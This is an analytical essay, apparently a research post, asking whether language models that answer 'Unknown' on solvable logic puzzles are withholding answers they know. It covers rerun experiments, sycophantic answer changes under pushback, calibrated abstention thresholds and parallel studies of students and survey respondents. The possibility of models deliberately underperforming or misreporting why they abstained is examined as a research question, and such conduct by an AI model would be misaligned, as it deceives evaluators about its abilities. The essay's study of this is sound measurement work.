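Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce "Unknown" once and "True" the next time. Ling and colleagues checked this by drawing three more answers to the questions on which a model had abstained, with "Unknown" still available. The model abstained all three times on 66.1% of them. (This is a different quantity from the 66.1% rerun accuracy, despite the identical figure.)

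On the other 33.9%, the model gave a definite answer at least once in three tries. A single repeat would therefore turn between 11% of abstentions (if each of these questions got one definite answer) and 34% (if each got three) into definite answers. If every abstained question had the same independent chance of producing "Unknown" on each try, the share would be about 13%.

This could account for much of a modest gap from chance. Suppose that on a repeat the model answers 13% of the questions it had abstained on, gets all of those right, and guesses on the remaining 87%. Its accuracy would be 56.5%, very close to the estimate for a plain rerun. Assuming that every new answer is right is generous, but the example shows that ordinary variation between attempts matters at this scale. A model that solves a puzzle on one attempt in eight has some ability to solve it, but it may not have had the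 solution on the attempt when it abstained.

### What a hint does when "Unknown" stays

Ling, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a missing control in an earlier paper, *WAKENLLM*. They collected questions that models had wrongly marked "Unknown" and asked them again with "Unknown" still among the choices. On FLD and FOLIO, the new prompt told the models that the questions could be solved by reasoning, that they should try harder, and that they must never answer "Unknown" because of their own limits.

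The published percentages make it possible to work out how many abstentions on answerable questions turned into correct answers:

| Model | FLD | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30 of 216 (14%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91 of 229 (40%) | 80 of 175 (46%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20 of 68 (29%) | 37 of 67 (55%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42 of 62 (68%) | 11 of 32 (34%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77 of 149 (52%) | 22 of 49 (45%) |

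(The table leaves out GPT-4o, whose published figures imply more corrected abstentions than abstentions.)

So a strongly worded hint can make models answer many of the questions they had abstained on, even when "Unknown" is still an option. The table doesn't show that they knew the answers, because a model that guessed a definite answer to every question would get half of them right. For the questions that models didn't answer correctly, the paper doesn't report how many on each dataset were wrong and how many stayed "Unknown". The models are also old, and the prompt was more forceful than a simple statement that the question has an answer.

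In the same experiment, Ling, Tang and colleagues resent the same prompt for the questions that were still "Unknown" after the hint, with the randomness setting raised. More than 95% of the results stayed the same for the two models they tested, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o. Abstentions that persist after the hint seem to be much more stable than abstentions in general.

They also told models that their earlier answer had been wrong and then suggested a label. On answerable FOLIO questions, Llama 3.1 8B ended up with the correct label 84% of the time when every suggestion was right and 3% of the time when every suggestion was wrong, compared with 46% without a suggestion. Models are evidently very easy to lead on questions where they have abstained, so it matters that the 2026 follow-up message doesn't favour either label.

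Showing the models their earlier reasoning had no consistent effect. Depending on the model and dataset, the share of corrected answers fell by as much as 18 points or rose by as much as 15, though these figures also include unanswerable questions. A rerun in the same conversation, where the model can still see its abstention, might therefore give a higher or lower result than one in a fresh conversation.

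### Second attempts and pushback in newer models

Experiments with newer models have mostly challenged definite answers rather than abstentions, but they give an idea of how much a second attempt can change. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They followed each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate run from the same first answer, with "You are wrong!" Neither message contains any information about the correct answer, yet the models corrected some of their mistakes:

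| Model | Wrong at first | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 10 (14%) | 11 (16%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31 | 7 (23%) | 11 (35%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 67 | 6 (9%) | 11 (16%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 127 | 12 (9%) | 18 (14%) |

The challenges also led models to abandon correct answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 72 after "Are you sure?", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 after "You are wrong!" A rerun audit can't detect these losses, because it includes only questions on which the model has earned no credit so far. Rerunning only GPT-5.2's mistakes would have shown six improvements and missed the 72 losses.

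Saadat and Nemzer had no condition that simply repeated the question, so some of these corrections might have happened anyway. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) includes such a condition. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 500 mathematics questions repeatedly within a conversation, without having its answers challenged, and its accuracy moved by only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. In the main experiment, repeatedly telling the same model to "Think again" lowered its accuracy from 40.7% to 30.1% at the worst point. The challenge seems to have mattered far more than the repetition. But stable accuracy can conceal changes in individual answers that cancel out, and these runs used the setting that makes a model's output most predictable.

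On very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10%, all the follow-up messages raised accuracy by around two points. He and colleagues suspect that the model was switching answers at random, which is more likely to help than hurt when nearly all of the first answers are wrong. A rerun of abstained questions starts from zero, so switching can only help. It is therefore essential to compare the result with chance rather than with the first score.

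Pushback has the largest effect on problems that models are least able to solve. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, tested eight models in conversations where a user insisted three times on a particular wrong answer. On logic puzzles that took many clues to check, the models adopted that answer in 35.5% of conversations when they couldn't solve the puzzle, and in 3.5% when they could. So when a model gives up "Unknown" under pressure, that alone doesn't show that it had a better answer, because it could just as easily have had no answer at all.

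With reasoning switched off, two of the models adopted the wrong answer on these puzzles 19.2% and 12.5% of the time. At maximum reasoning effort, neither ever did, and Yang and colleagues report that the models solved puzzles on which they had previously deferred to the user. A request for more care could have a similar but smaller effect if it leads a model to reason for longer. The rerun would then measure what the model can do with more effort.

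The wording of an earlier turn can also change how often models abstain. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports that, when the evidence was neutral, an insistent user raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5. A confident earlier turn from the assistant lowered abstention by 31.9 points in Gemma. The experiment changed the speaker and the wording together, and the insistent user asked the model to confirm a claim, which may have led it to say it couldn't. The results therefore don't show that insistence causes abstention, but they make it risky to assume that a follow-up message has no effect of its own.

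### Separating the effects

A tester can separate the missing option from the follow-up message by running the same abstained questions under four conditions:

| Condition | Conversation | Message with the request for care and the hint | "Unknown" available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat with the option kept | Fresh | No | Yes |
| Plain rerun | Fresh | No | No |
| Hint with the option kept | Continued | Yes | Yes |
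| Follow-up rerun | Continued | Yes | No |

Repeating the original prompt shows how many abstentions disappear by chance and how often the new answers are right. Adding the hint while keeping the "Unknown" option also includes the effects of a second attempt, more effort and pressure. The hint message should match the follow-up rerun word for word, except that it allows "Unknown".

Scores with and without "Unknown" aren't directly comparable, since a model earns no points on questions where it abstains again. A fair comparison gives half a point for each remaining abstention on a true/false question, which is what the model would earn on average by guessing. If R is the share of correct answers and U the share of remaining abstentions, the adjusted score is R + U/2.

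Suppose the model abstained on 100 questions. With the hint and "Unknown" still available, it gets 20 right and 8 wrong, and abstains again on 72. Its adjusted score is 20 + 36, or 56%. If the follow-up rerun gives 66%, then 6 of the 16 points above chance appear even with the option in place, and removing the option adds the other 10. Those 10 points are the best evidence that the model had relevant information that it did not use while it could abstain.

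This comparison also deals with most of the Bayes' rule problem. The message in both conditions states that the question can be reasoned out, so removing "Unknown" gives the model little new information. But when the repeat is compared with the plain rerun, the missing option itself hints that the question can be reasoned out.

All four conditions need the same reasoning settings and several draws per question. The tester should also record how much reasoning the model writes, because a follow-up message that doubles the reasoning changes more than the options. Running the conditions on questions the model originally answered would show how many correct answers become wrong after the follow-up message, and would test the assumption behind the 57% estimate.

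## Partial knowledge and sensible abstention

Even if a rerun changed nothing except the list of options, a model that had hidden nothing could beat chance on its abstentions. All it needs is partial knowledge and a reason to be careful. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. A respondent with probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if

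p > c/(1 + c)

With c = 1, the threshold is 50%. The more likely answer to a true/false question always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining gains nothing. With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. A respondent who is 70% sure of "True" should then abstain, because answering would score an average of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 points.

Suppose this respondent abstains on 100 true/false questions, and its confidence in the more likely answer is spread evenly from 0.50 to 0.75. Suppose also that it is *calibrated*, meaning it is right 60% of the time when it is 60% sure, and so on. Its average confidence is 0.625, so under forced choice it gets about 62.5% right. The known-share formula, 2P − 1, then gives 25% "known", although the respondent held no answer with more than 75% confidence. Answering all 100 questions in the original test would have lowered its score by about 50 points.

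Higher penalties make the problem worse:

| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Confidence needed to answer | Rerun accuracy with an even spread | "Known share" by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 70% | 40% |

### All-or-none or graded knowledge

If knowledge were all-or-none, as the known-share formula assumes, an honest respondent would abstain only when it didn't know the answer, so its forced answers would be no better than guesses. Accuracy above the guess rate would then mean that a respondent had withheld answers it knew.

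In signal detection theory, a respondent answers "True" when the evidence for true is strong enough, "False" when the evidence for false is strong enough, and "Unknown" in between. Without the "Unknown" option, the respondent has to divide the middle range between "True" and "False", and the weak evidence there still favors the correct answer more often than not.

Suppose a respondent has a sensitivity (d′) of 1, with equal numbers of True and False questions and a 3-point penalty for wrong answers. Under the standard model with normal curves, it should abstain on about 67% of the questions. It gets 83% of its voluntary answers right, and would get 62% of the abstained questions right if forced to choose. These results are very close to those in the example with the even spread, and again the respondent hid nothing.

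Psychologists tested the two accounts by asking people for second choices. In the classic experiments, an observer said which of several time intervals contained a faint signal, then named the next most likely one. If detection were all-or-none, an observer whose first choice was wrong must have missed the signal entirely, so the second choice would be a blind guess, right a third of the time with four intervals. Observers' second choices were right more often than chance, which counted against the simplest all-or-none theory. They evidently had some information about the signal even when their first choice was wrong.

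*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim research report, describes a similar experiment, the Second Chance Game. Models saw a multiple-choice question they had answered before, were told that their answer had been wrong, and had to answer again without seeing that answer. Nearly all the models scored above chance on questions they really had got wrong. The exceptions were the Claude 3 models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on one of the two question sets.

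Probabilities were also available for four of the models. When these models changed their answer, they chose their original second-ranked option 43.5% to 73.1% of the time, depending on the model and question set. Picking at random from the other three options would give 33%. So the original probabilities contained a ranking of the remaining options, as a graded account predicts. Some of the correct second answers may still have come from a better second attempt.

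Ling and colleagues' rerun has much the same form. The model had wrongly chosen "Unknown" from three labels, and the rerun asked for its second choice. If we set aside the effects of the follow-up message, above-chance accuracy rules out a model that abstains only when it has no evidence. But it is equally consistent with a model that abstains when its evidence is weak and one that withholds complete answers.

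### Comparing accuracy with the threshold

A better test starts from the confidence threshold, t, that the instructions imply. A calibrated respondent that follows the instructions abstains only when its chance of being right is t or less, so its accuracy on those questions should be no higher than t, apart from luck. With a 3-point penalty, 85% accuracy on a rerun would be suspicious, but 66% would not.

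We can also work out how many abstentions must have broken the rule. Let w be the share of abstained questions on which the respondent's chance of being right was above t. At best it gets all of these right, and it gets at most a fraction t of the others right:

P ≤ w + (1 − w)t, so w ≥ (P − t)/(1 − t)

This is the known-share formula with the threshold in place of the guess rate. At t = 50% it reduces to 2P − 1, so the 32% that Ling and colleagues calculated is also the minimum share of abstentions that break a rule to answer whenever confidence exceeds 50%. At t = 75%, their pooled accuracy of 66.1% gives no evidence that any abstention was unjustified. Their highest result, 83.4%, implies that at least 34% of the abstentions were unjustified, without allowing for sampling error or the follow-up message.

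A result below the threshold doesn't show that every abstention was sensible, because P is an average. A respondent that was 95% sure on half of the abstained questions and 50% sure on the rest would score 72.5%, which is below the 75% threshold, even though it should have answered the questions it was 95% sure about.

Rerun accuracy above the abstention threshold doesn't prove suppression either. An underconfident respondent might put its chances at 70% on questions where it is right 90% of the time. Under a 75% threshold, it would abstain in good faith because it is poorly calibrated, and then score 90% in the rerun.

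### When no one states the penalty

Many tests don't penalise wrong answers, so c and the threshold are both zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the respondent believes. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

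They propose adding the rule to each question: answer only if you are more than t confident, because mistakes cost t/(1 − t) points. This is the same threshold rule worked backwards, from the confidence required to the penalty. (Their preprint gives the penalty for t = 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

Ling and colleagues did not state a penalty in their prompts, explain the grading, or mention that every question was answerable. A model that knew the grading and knew that every question was answerable should never have abstained. Without that information, a model could reasonably answer only when it was at least 75% or 80% confident, since developers want models to abstain rather than state falsehoods.

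Without a stated rule, a tester can only work out which confidence thresholds would make the abstentions sensible. Average accuracy on sensibly abstained questions can't exceed the threshold, so the threshold must be at least as high as the rerun accuracy. The pooled 66.1% would follow if the model's confidence were spread evenly between 50% and a threshold of 82%, which corresponds to a penalty of about 4.6 points for a wrong answer. The highest result, 83.4%, would require a threshold at least that high. If the threshold were only slightly higher, the model's confidence would have to be just below it on nearly all the abstained questions. Sensible caution is therefore a fairly natural explanation for the pooled figure, but it seems strained as an explanation for the highest result.

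The effect of difficulty gives some support to the graded account. On FLD, Ling and colleagues found that models abstained more often on puzzles that needed longer proofs (rank correlation 0.32), as we'd expect if confidence falls as a deduction gets longer. However, abstention could exceed 20% even on puzzles with one to three steps, where these models should have been more confident.

### When "Unknown" is a claim about the facts

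The threshold rule depends on "Unknown" meaning "I am not sure enough". If the model instead treats "Unknown" as the label for conclusions that the facts neither prove nor disprove, a correct "Unknown" earns the same credit as a correct "True", and the model's best choice is the most probable of the three labels.

Rerun accuracy can be much higher than the 75% in the Bayes' rule example. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.48, "False" 0.02 and "Unknown" 0.50, the same calculation gives 0.48/0.50, or 96%, even though "Unknown" was the best answer it could have given. Under this reading, sensible abstention is compatible with any rerun accuracy below 100%, so the threshold test no longer works.

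The models seem to use "Unknown" partly in this sense. They chose it on 85.1% of the questions where it was the correct label and on 34.5% of the answerable ones. At those rates, on a test with equal numbers of True, False and Unknown questions, "Unknown" would be correct about 55% of the times a model chose it. Random guessing would make it correct a third of the time, so the choice gives some information about the puzzle, although it is often wrong.

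Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had abstained on answerable questions because of their own incapability or because the question was objectively unanswerable. The models chose "objectively unanswerable" in 94.6% to 100% of cases. Ling and colleagues see this as an introspective gap, in which a model reports lacking an ability that it has. A simpler explanation is that the models were repeating their earlier answer, since they had already labelled the conclusion as undetermined, which means nearly the same thing. The models' explanation was wrong, since every one of these questions had an answer, but a model that had misjudged the puzzle would give it too.

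Some outputs mix the two meanings. When "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown" as the extra option, one model wrote that it could not determine the truth value from the premises, then picked "Cerulean" as a "placeholder for uncertainty". A tester could separate the meanings by offering both "the facts do not settle this" and "I could not work it out". The threshold test would then apply only to the second option, which would have a stated score.

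### Whether models follow a stated rule

Stating the rule tells the tester what a sensible respondent would do, but a model may not follow it. According to Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four frontier models in a 2026 article in *Nature*. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four would have done better by abstaining on every question. These are their average points per question on SimpleQA, where abstaining throughout scores 0:

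| Model | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) | Threshold 90% (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

A negative score means that the model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the required threshold. So these models answered some questions too readily, and they may also have declined others that they would have got right.

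Moon's own experiment tests smaller models with published weights. It includes four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each in three versions from different stages of training, and other models with up to 32 billion. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA. Moon instructed them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below the threshold, and told them that an abstention would earn that fraction of a point. Because a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one earned 0, the threshold is the same as in the penalty version.

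On half of the questions, Moon also added one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At a threshold of 75%, this line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% had almost no effect by comparison. It should have increased abstention or left it unchanged, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it.

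Without the line, the models also made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of the questions, declining at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. For the final version of OLMo 3 7B, the figure was 40.1%. A respondent with fixed beliefs could not do this while following the rule, although the stated threshold might itself have changed a model's beliefs.

One possible explanation is that the models couldn't estimate how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon showed each of the 12 versions its own answers to 50 questions, told it the probability that each answer was correct, and asked whether it would give that answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the average score was 0.037. Two larger models scored higher, Qwen3-14B at 0.46 and Phi-4 at 0.31. But when they answered questions themselves, with the "I abstain"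 line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively.

Training helped only partly. After Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 17% of questions at an unfamiliar threshold of 30% and 31% at the stricter threshold of 50%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but when asked to reply in a few words, it answered 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%.

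These results complicate the threshold test, because a model's rerun accuracy may be above the stated threshold even if the threshold had no effect on its abstentions. Before using the test, a tester should state several thresholds and check that abstention rises with them. The evidence that abstention hardly changes comes from fairly small models, and the frontier models in the *Nature* article did abstain more at higher thresholds.

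### A result above chance and below the threshold

Moon's data also contain something close to a rerun, because the models answered the same questions under an instruction never to abstain. At a 50% threshold, with the "I abstain" line, OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions. When instructed never to abstain, it answered 32% of those 483 correctly.

An accuracy of 32% is far above chance for free-text questions but well below the 50% threshold. Under the stated rule, abstaining on all 483 questions earned about 242 points, and answering them all would have earned about 155. An auditor who looked only at the gap from chance would miss this and conclude that the model had hidden a great deal.

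That doesn't make all of those abstentions sensible. To find the questions the models were more likely to get right, Moon used P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. After adjusting P(True) to match the models' actual accuracy, Moon accepted a model's answer only when the adjusted value was above 50%. Across the 12 versions, this rule answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the models decided for themselves with the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7% and got 82% of those right. The rule scored higher than the model's own decisions for all 12 versions, including OLMo 3.

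So the models had usable information about many of the questions they declined, which the average of 32% did not show. But the adjustment relied on knowing which answers were correct, and the models did not know this. When Moon adjusted P(True) on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the advantage disappeared, and at a threshold of 75% the rule did worse than abstaining on every question.

### Predicting their own success

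Sensible abstention depends on whether a model can tell which questions it would get right. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. P(True) ranged from 0.66 to 0.83 on this measure across Moon's 12 versions. Using the model's probability of "Yes" when asked beforehand whether it knew the answer gave 0.68 to 0.77.

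The models' stated confidence was a much less useful guide to their chances of being right. The final version of OLMo 3 gave a confidence of at least 90% for 93% of its answers, but none of the 12 versions got more than 61% right when they had to answer everything. Stated confidence, taken at face value, is therefore an unreliable way to tell whether an abstention fell below the threshold.

*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* tested models' self-knowledge through their decisions instead of their self-reports. In its Delegate Game, a model could answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate, and the goal was to get as many right as possible between them. Before the game, the model saw how well the teammate did on similar questions. If the model can recognise its own weak spots, it should keep questions it had answered correctly in an earlier test.

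Most of the models showed some of this ability. The correlation between keeping a question rather than delegating it and having answered it correctly earlier was at most 0.32, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge. Even that may overstate their self-knowledge, because models could also judge difficulty from surface features such as the length of the question. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too little. All these models are now old, so the best current ones may do better.

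A correlation of 0.32 still allows many accidental successes on abstained questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer half the questions on a four-option test, and it abstains on half of the test. With that correlation, it would be right on 66% of the questions it answers, and on 34% of the rest if forced to answer them. The 34% is nine points above chance, and the formula would give a known share of 12%. The model may have been able to answer some of those questions easily, but abstained because it misjudged its chances.

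## The same experiment with students and survey respondents

Medical educators ran this experiment on students long before anyone tried it on language models. In *The effect of a ‘don't know’ option on test scores*, Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues (1999) gave end-of-module true/false tests to second- and third-year medical students at Maastricht University. The students first answered every question with "true", "false" or "don't know", then replaced each "don't know" with "true" or "false". Their scores on the replaced answers were 4.5% higher than expected from random guessing in one test and 5.9% higher in the other.

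If these are percentage points above 50%, the students got 54.5% and 55.9% of the replaced answers right. If they are instead right answers minus wrong ones, which was how the tests were normally scored, accuracy was only about 52% and 53%. The first reading is probably correct, given how total scores changed. Replacing the "don't know" answers raised the average total by 2.5 points out of 100 in one test and 3.4 in the other. At 54.5% accuracy, a hundred replaced answers would add 9 points (54.5 right minus 45.5 wrong), so a gain of 2.5 points means that students had chosen "don't know" on about 28% of the questions. The same calculation gives 29% for the other test. On the second reading, they would have chosen it on more than half of the questions, which is hard to believe of a module they had just finished.

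The known-share formula converts them to 9% and 12%, far below the 32% that Ling and colleagues calculated for language models. The students' accuracy was much closer to the 57% estimated for a plain rerun of those models. Partial knowledge could also explain all of the students' above-chance accuracy. Students whose confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 59% would be right 54.5% of the time without being sure of any answer.

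### Formula scoring and Lord's assumption

Tests with a "don't know" option often use *formula scoring*, in which a wrong answer loses points and "don't know" scores zero. According to *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, this is meant to keep lucky guesses out of the score and to teach students to recognise what they don't know, a useful habit for a doctor. The penalty depends on the number of options. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017) describes the Dutch progress test, which roughly 10,000 medical students took four times a year. Its penalties ranged from a full point on two-option questions to a quarter of a point on five-option ones.

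Under these penalties a blind guess earns nothing on average, so a student whose confidence is even slightly above chance gains on average by answering. But at 55% confidence on a true/false question, answering earns only a tenth of a point on average and has a 45% chance of losing a whole point. A student who dislikes losing points may well choose "don't know".

In the 1970s, the psychometrician Frederic Lord defended formula scoring on the assumption that students omit only the questions on which they could do no better than guess at random. If so, omitting these questions instead of guessing doesn't lower scores on average, and it makes them more reliable because luck affects them less. Students who were then made to answer the omitted questions would have exactly chance accuracy.

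The Maastricht results contradict this assumption, but only slightly. The average loss of 2.5 to 3.4 points was 23% to 31% of the 11-point standard deviation of scores. Cautious students would have lost more. A student who left 60 of 100 questions blank, and would have been as accurate on them as the average student, lost 5 to 7 points.

Formula scoring did reduce the noise. Reliability, which is 1 when scores contain no random error, was 0.72 and 0.74 with the "don't know" option and 0.66 in both tests without it. Muijtjens and colleagues therefore saw a trade-off, in which making students answer every question reduces bias but adds noise.

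*The progress test of medicine*, an account of the Dutch test, describes a similar exercise in which students marked the option they thought most likely whenever they did not know the answer. The percentage of correct answers was higher than under formula scoring, and the article takes the difference as support for the idea that forcing students to answer brings out partial knowledge. This is weak evidence, because replacing blanks with guesses would have raised the percentage even if the students had guessed at random. The answers that replaced the blanks would show partial knowledge only if they were correct more often than chance.

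### Radiology residents at chance

A larger experiment allows this comparison. In *The don't know option in progress testing* (2015), Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues randomly divided 337 Dutch radiology residents into two groups and split a 200-question true/false test into halves A and B. One group took A with formula scoring and a "don't know" option, then B without either. The other group took B with both, then A without either.

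Ravesloot and colleagues don't give the residents' accuracy on the questions they would have declined, but it can be calculated from the published averages with the method used earlier to estimate a plain rerun for language models. The calculation again assumes that the option to decline didn't affect accuracy on the other questions.

| | Half A | Half B |
|---|---|---|
| Right minus wrong, with "don't know" available | 31.5% | 34.3% |
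| "Don't know" answers | 26.4% | 29.8% |
| Right answers, with "don't know" available (calculated) | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| Right answers, without "don't know" | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Implied accuracy on the declined questions | 49% | 51% |

Across both halves, the implied accuracy is 50.0%. The groups swapped halves, so any difference in their ability should largely cancel out. The estimate is uncertain by a few percentage points, and the half without "don't know" always came second, when the residents may have been tired. They were also not used to taking the test without that option. Even so, the residents seem to have lost almost nothing by declining to answer, as Lord would have predicted.

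### Caution as a personal trait

An average can hide large differences between people. If two students know the same amount, the one more willing to guess should get a higher formula score whenever guesses beat chance. To test for this, Ravesloot and colleagues measured each resident's knowledge by their score on the half without a "don't know" option, and their caution by the number of "don't know" answers they gave on the other half.

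Training length, gender and group explained 33% of the variation in formula scores. The measure of knowledge explained another 27%, and use of "don't know" explained a further 8%. Ravesloot and colleagues conclude that caution distorts the scores considerably, and more so for residents who know more. Women chose "don't know" about 3 percentage points more often than comparable men but lost fewer points for each use, and overall they were at no disadvantage.

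The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table. Among men who scored the same without the "don't know" option, each additional "don't know" was associated with a formula score 0.39 points lower. If caution caused all of that loss, answering instead would have gained them 0.39 points per question, which requires accuracy of about 70%. The same calculation gives about 63% for women, while the averages imply 50%.

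A more likely explanation is that the test without "don't know" measured knowledge poorly. Its reliability averaged only 0.62, compared with 0.74 for the formula-scored version, so two residents with equal scores on it could differ considerably in knowledge. The one who knew less would tend to choose "don't know" more often and get a lower formula score. Some of the apparent effect of caution is therefore probably due to differences in knowledge.

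This objection doesn't apply to a newer and much larger study, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), which followed 5,914 students at seven Dutch medical schools as the progress test changed format. The old version used formula scoring and had a question mark option for "don't know". The new one has no such option, and a computer chooses each question based on how the student has done so far.

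Students who had used the question mark more often did better on the new test than others with the same score on the old one. In the first-year group, a student one standard deviation above average in question-mark use scored 0.47 standard deviations higher on the new test than a student with average use and the same old score. The effect fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth-year group. Imperfect measurement of knowledge would tend to produce the opposite result, because students who know less normally leave more questions unanswered. This suggests that cautious students, particularly the less experienced ones, had been losing marks by choosing the question mark.

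But van Wijk and colleagues compared tests taken at different times, mostly in successive academic years. Cautious students may also be more diligent, and may have learned more between the tests. The results were less consistent when the researchers sorted students into clusters with similar patterns of scores. In the fifth-year group, the effect became mostly negative within clusters. One cluster of 236 students had used the question mark less than any other cluster in their year group and scored above average on the old test but below average on the new one. The researchers defined the clusters partly by the new test scores they were trying to explain, so the sorting itself may have produced some of these patterns.

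### Does "don't know" hide political knowledge?

Political scientists have had the same argument about surveys, which often measure how informed the public is by asking factual questions about politics. Jeffery Mondak and his collaborators argued that surveys with a "don't know" option underestimate political knowledge, because some people's personalities make them less willing to guess. A group that guesses more readily than another will also look better informed than it is. Mondak recommended questions with fixed answer choices and no explicit "don't know" option.

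Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys*, tested the claim by asking people who had chosen "don't know" for their best guess. The guesses were statistically no better than chance. The researchers concluded that the "don't know" answers concealed little partial knowledge, and advised caution about Mondak's recommendation.

How much a "no better than chance" result shows depends on how many guesses the researchers collected. To have an 80% probability of detecting 54.5% accuracy on true/false questions, they need nearly 1,000 independent answers, but about 75 are enough to detect 66% accuracy. Finding no gap between accuracy and chance is therefore good evidence against widespread hidden knowledge, but a modest-sized survey could easily miss a gap as small as Maastricht's.

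Luskin and Bullock (2011) ran a randomised experiment with live-interview respondents in two American survey programmes and found no evidence that people hid knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option*, repeated the experiment online with 2,613 people. They came from the Cooperative Congressional Election Study (an academic survey), Google Surveys, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Some respondents got instructions that encouraged "don't know" and others got instructions that encouraged guessing, but nobody had to answer.

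The *Supplement for Mechanical Turk and the “Don’t Know” Option* gives the effect of encouraging guesses, as the average change in the number of answers per person:

| Respondents | Change in "don't know" answers | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | −0.33 | +0.30 |
| Cooperative Congressional Election Study | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Google Surveys | −0.12 | +0.03 |

On Mechanical Turk, the number of correct answers rose almost as much as the number of "don't know" answers fell. That would mean the workers got about 90% of the extra answers right. The estimate is very imprecise, and the instruction to guess may also have affected questions they would have answered anyway. Still, this result is the clearest sign of withheld knowledge in any of these human experiments.

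Brown and Pope attribute this result to the workers' experience. Mechanical Turk tasks often include attention checks and other quality controls, which teach workers to avoid mistakes. The workers then carry that habit into a survey that doesn't penalize mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how much experience people had, and other differences between the three groups of respondents could have contributed.

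The other two results are weaker evidence than they appear. Encouraging guesses removed only about one "don't know" in seven or eight. Even if every new answer had been correct, the average score would have risen by at most 0.14, which is less than the margin of error of about 0.2. Brown and Pope present these samples as successful replications of Luskin and Bullock. The samples did respond differently from the Mechanical Turk sample, but so few answers changed that any hidden knowledge in them was unlikely to be detected.

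Jessee (2015), in *“Don’t Know” Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, looked for hidden knowledge without asking anyone to guess. His statistical model uses the whole set of answers to estimate how much each person knows, and how likely someone at each level of knowledge is to answer correctly, answer incorrectly or say "don't know". If "don't know" concealed partial knowledge, the people who say it should know more than those who answer incorrectly but less than those who answer correctly. Jessee estimated that they knew less than either group. This held for people who scored high and low on each of five standard personality measures, so he also rejects Mondak's claim about personality.

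This is strong evidence against the idea that people who say "don't know" are better informed than people who answer wrongly. It doesn't show how accurate the people who say "don't know" would be if they had to answer. People who answer wrongly may have partial knowledge, and those who say "don't know" could have less and still beat chance.

Even if people who know an answer rarely say "don't know", they can produce a noticeable gap from chance, because "don't know" answers are also fairly rare. *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting* cites several studies, including those by Luskin and Bullock and by Sturgis and colleagues, as suggesting that roughly 3% of people who know an answer still choose "don't know". That figure seems to favour the sceptics, but the audit measures a different percentage, the share of "don't know" answers that come from people who know. Suppose 60 people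 out of 100 know an answer and 3% of them, about two people, say "don't know". If 20 people say "don't know" in total, the known share is 9%, the same as in the first Maastricht test.

### Why the results differ

The most obvious difference between the tests and the surveys is that students lose points for wrong answers, which gives them a reason to withhold weak hunches. Survey respondents face no penalty and can offer their hunches, so those who still answer "don't know" should mostly have none. That fits the Maastricht and survey results. Mechanical Turk workers faced no formal penalty either, but past penalties may have led them to withhold hunches too.

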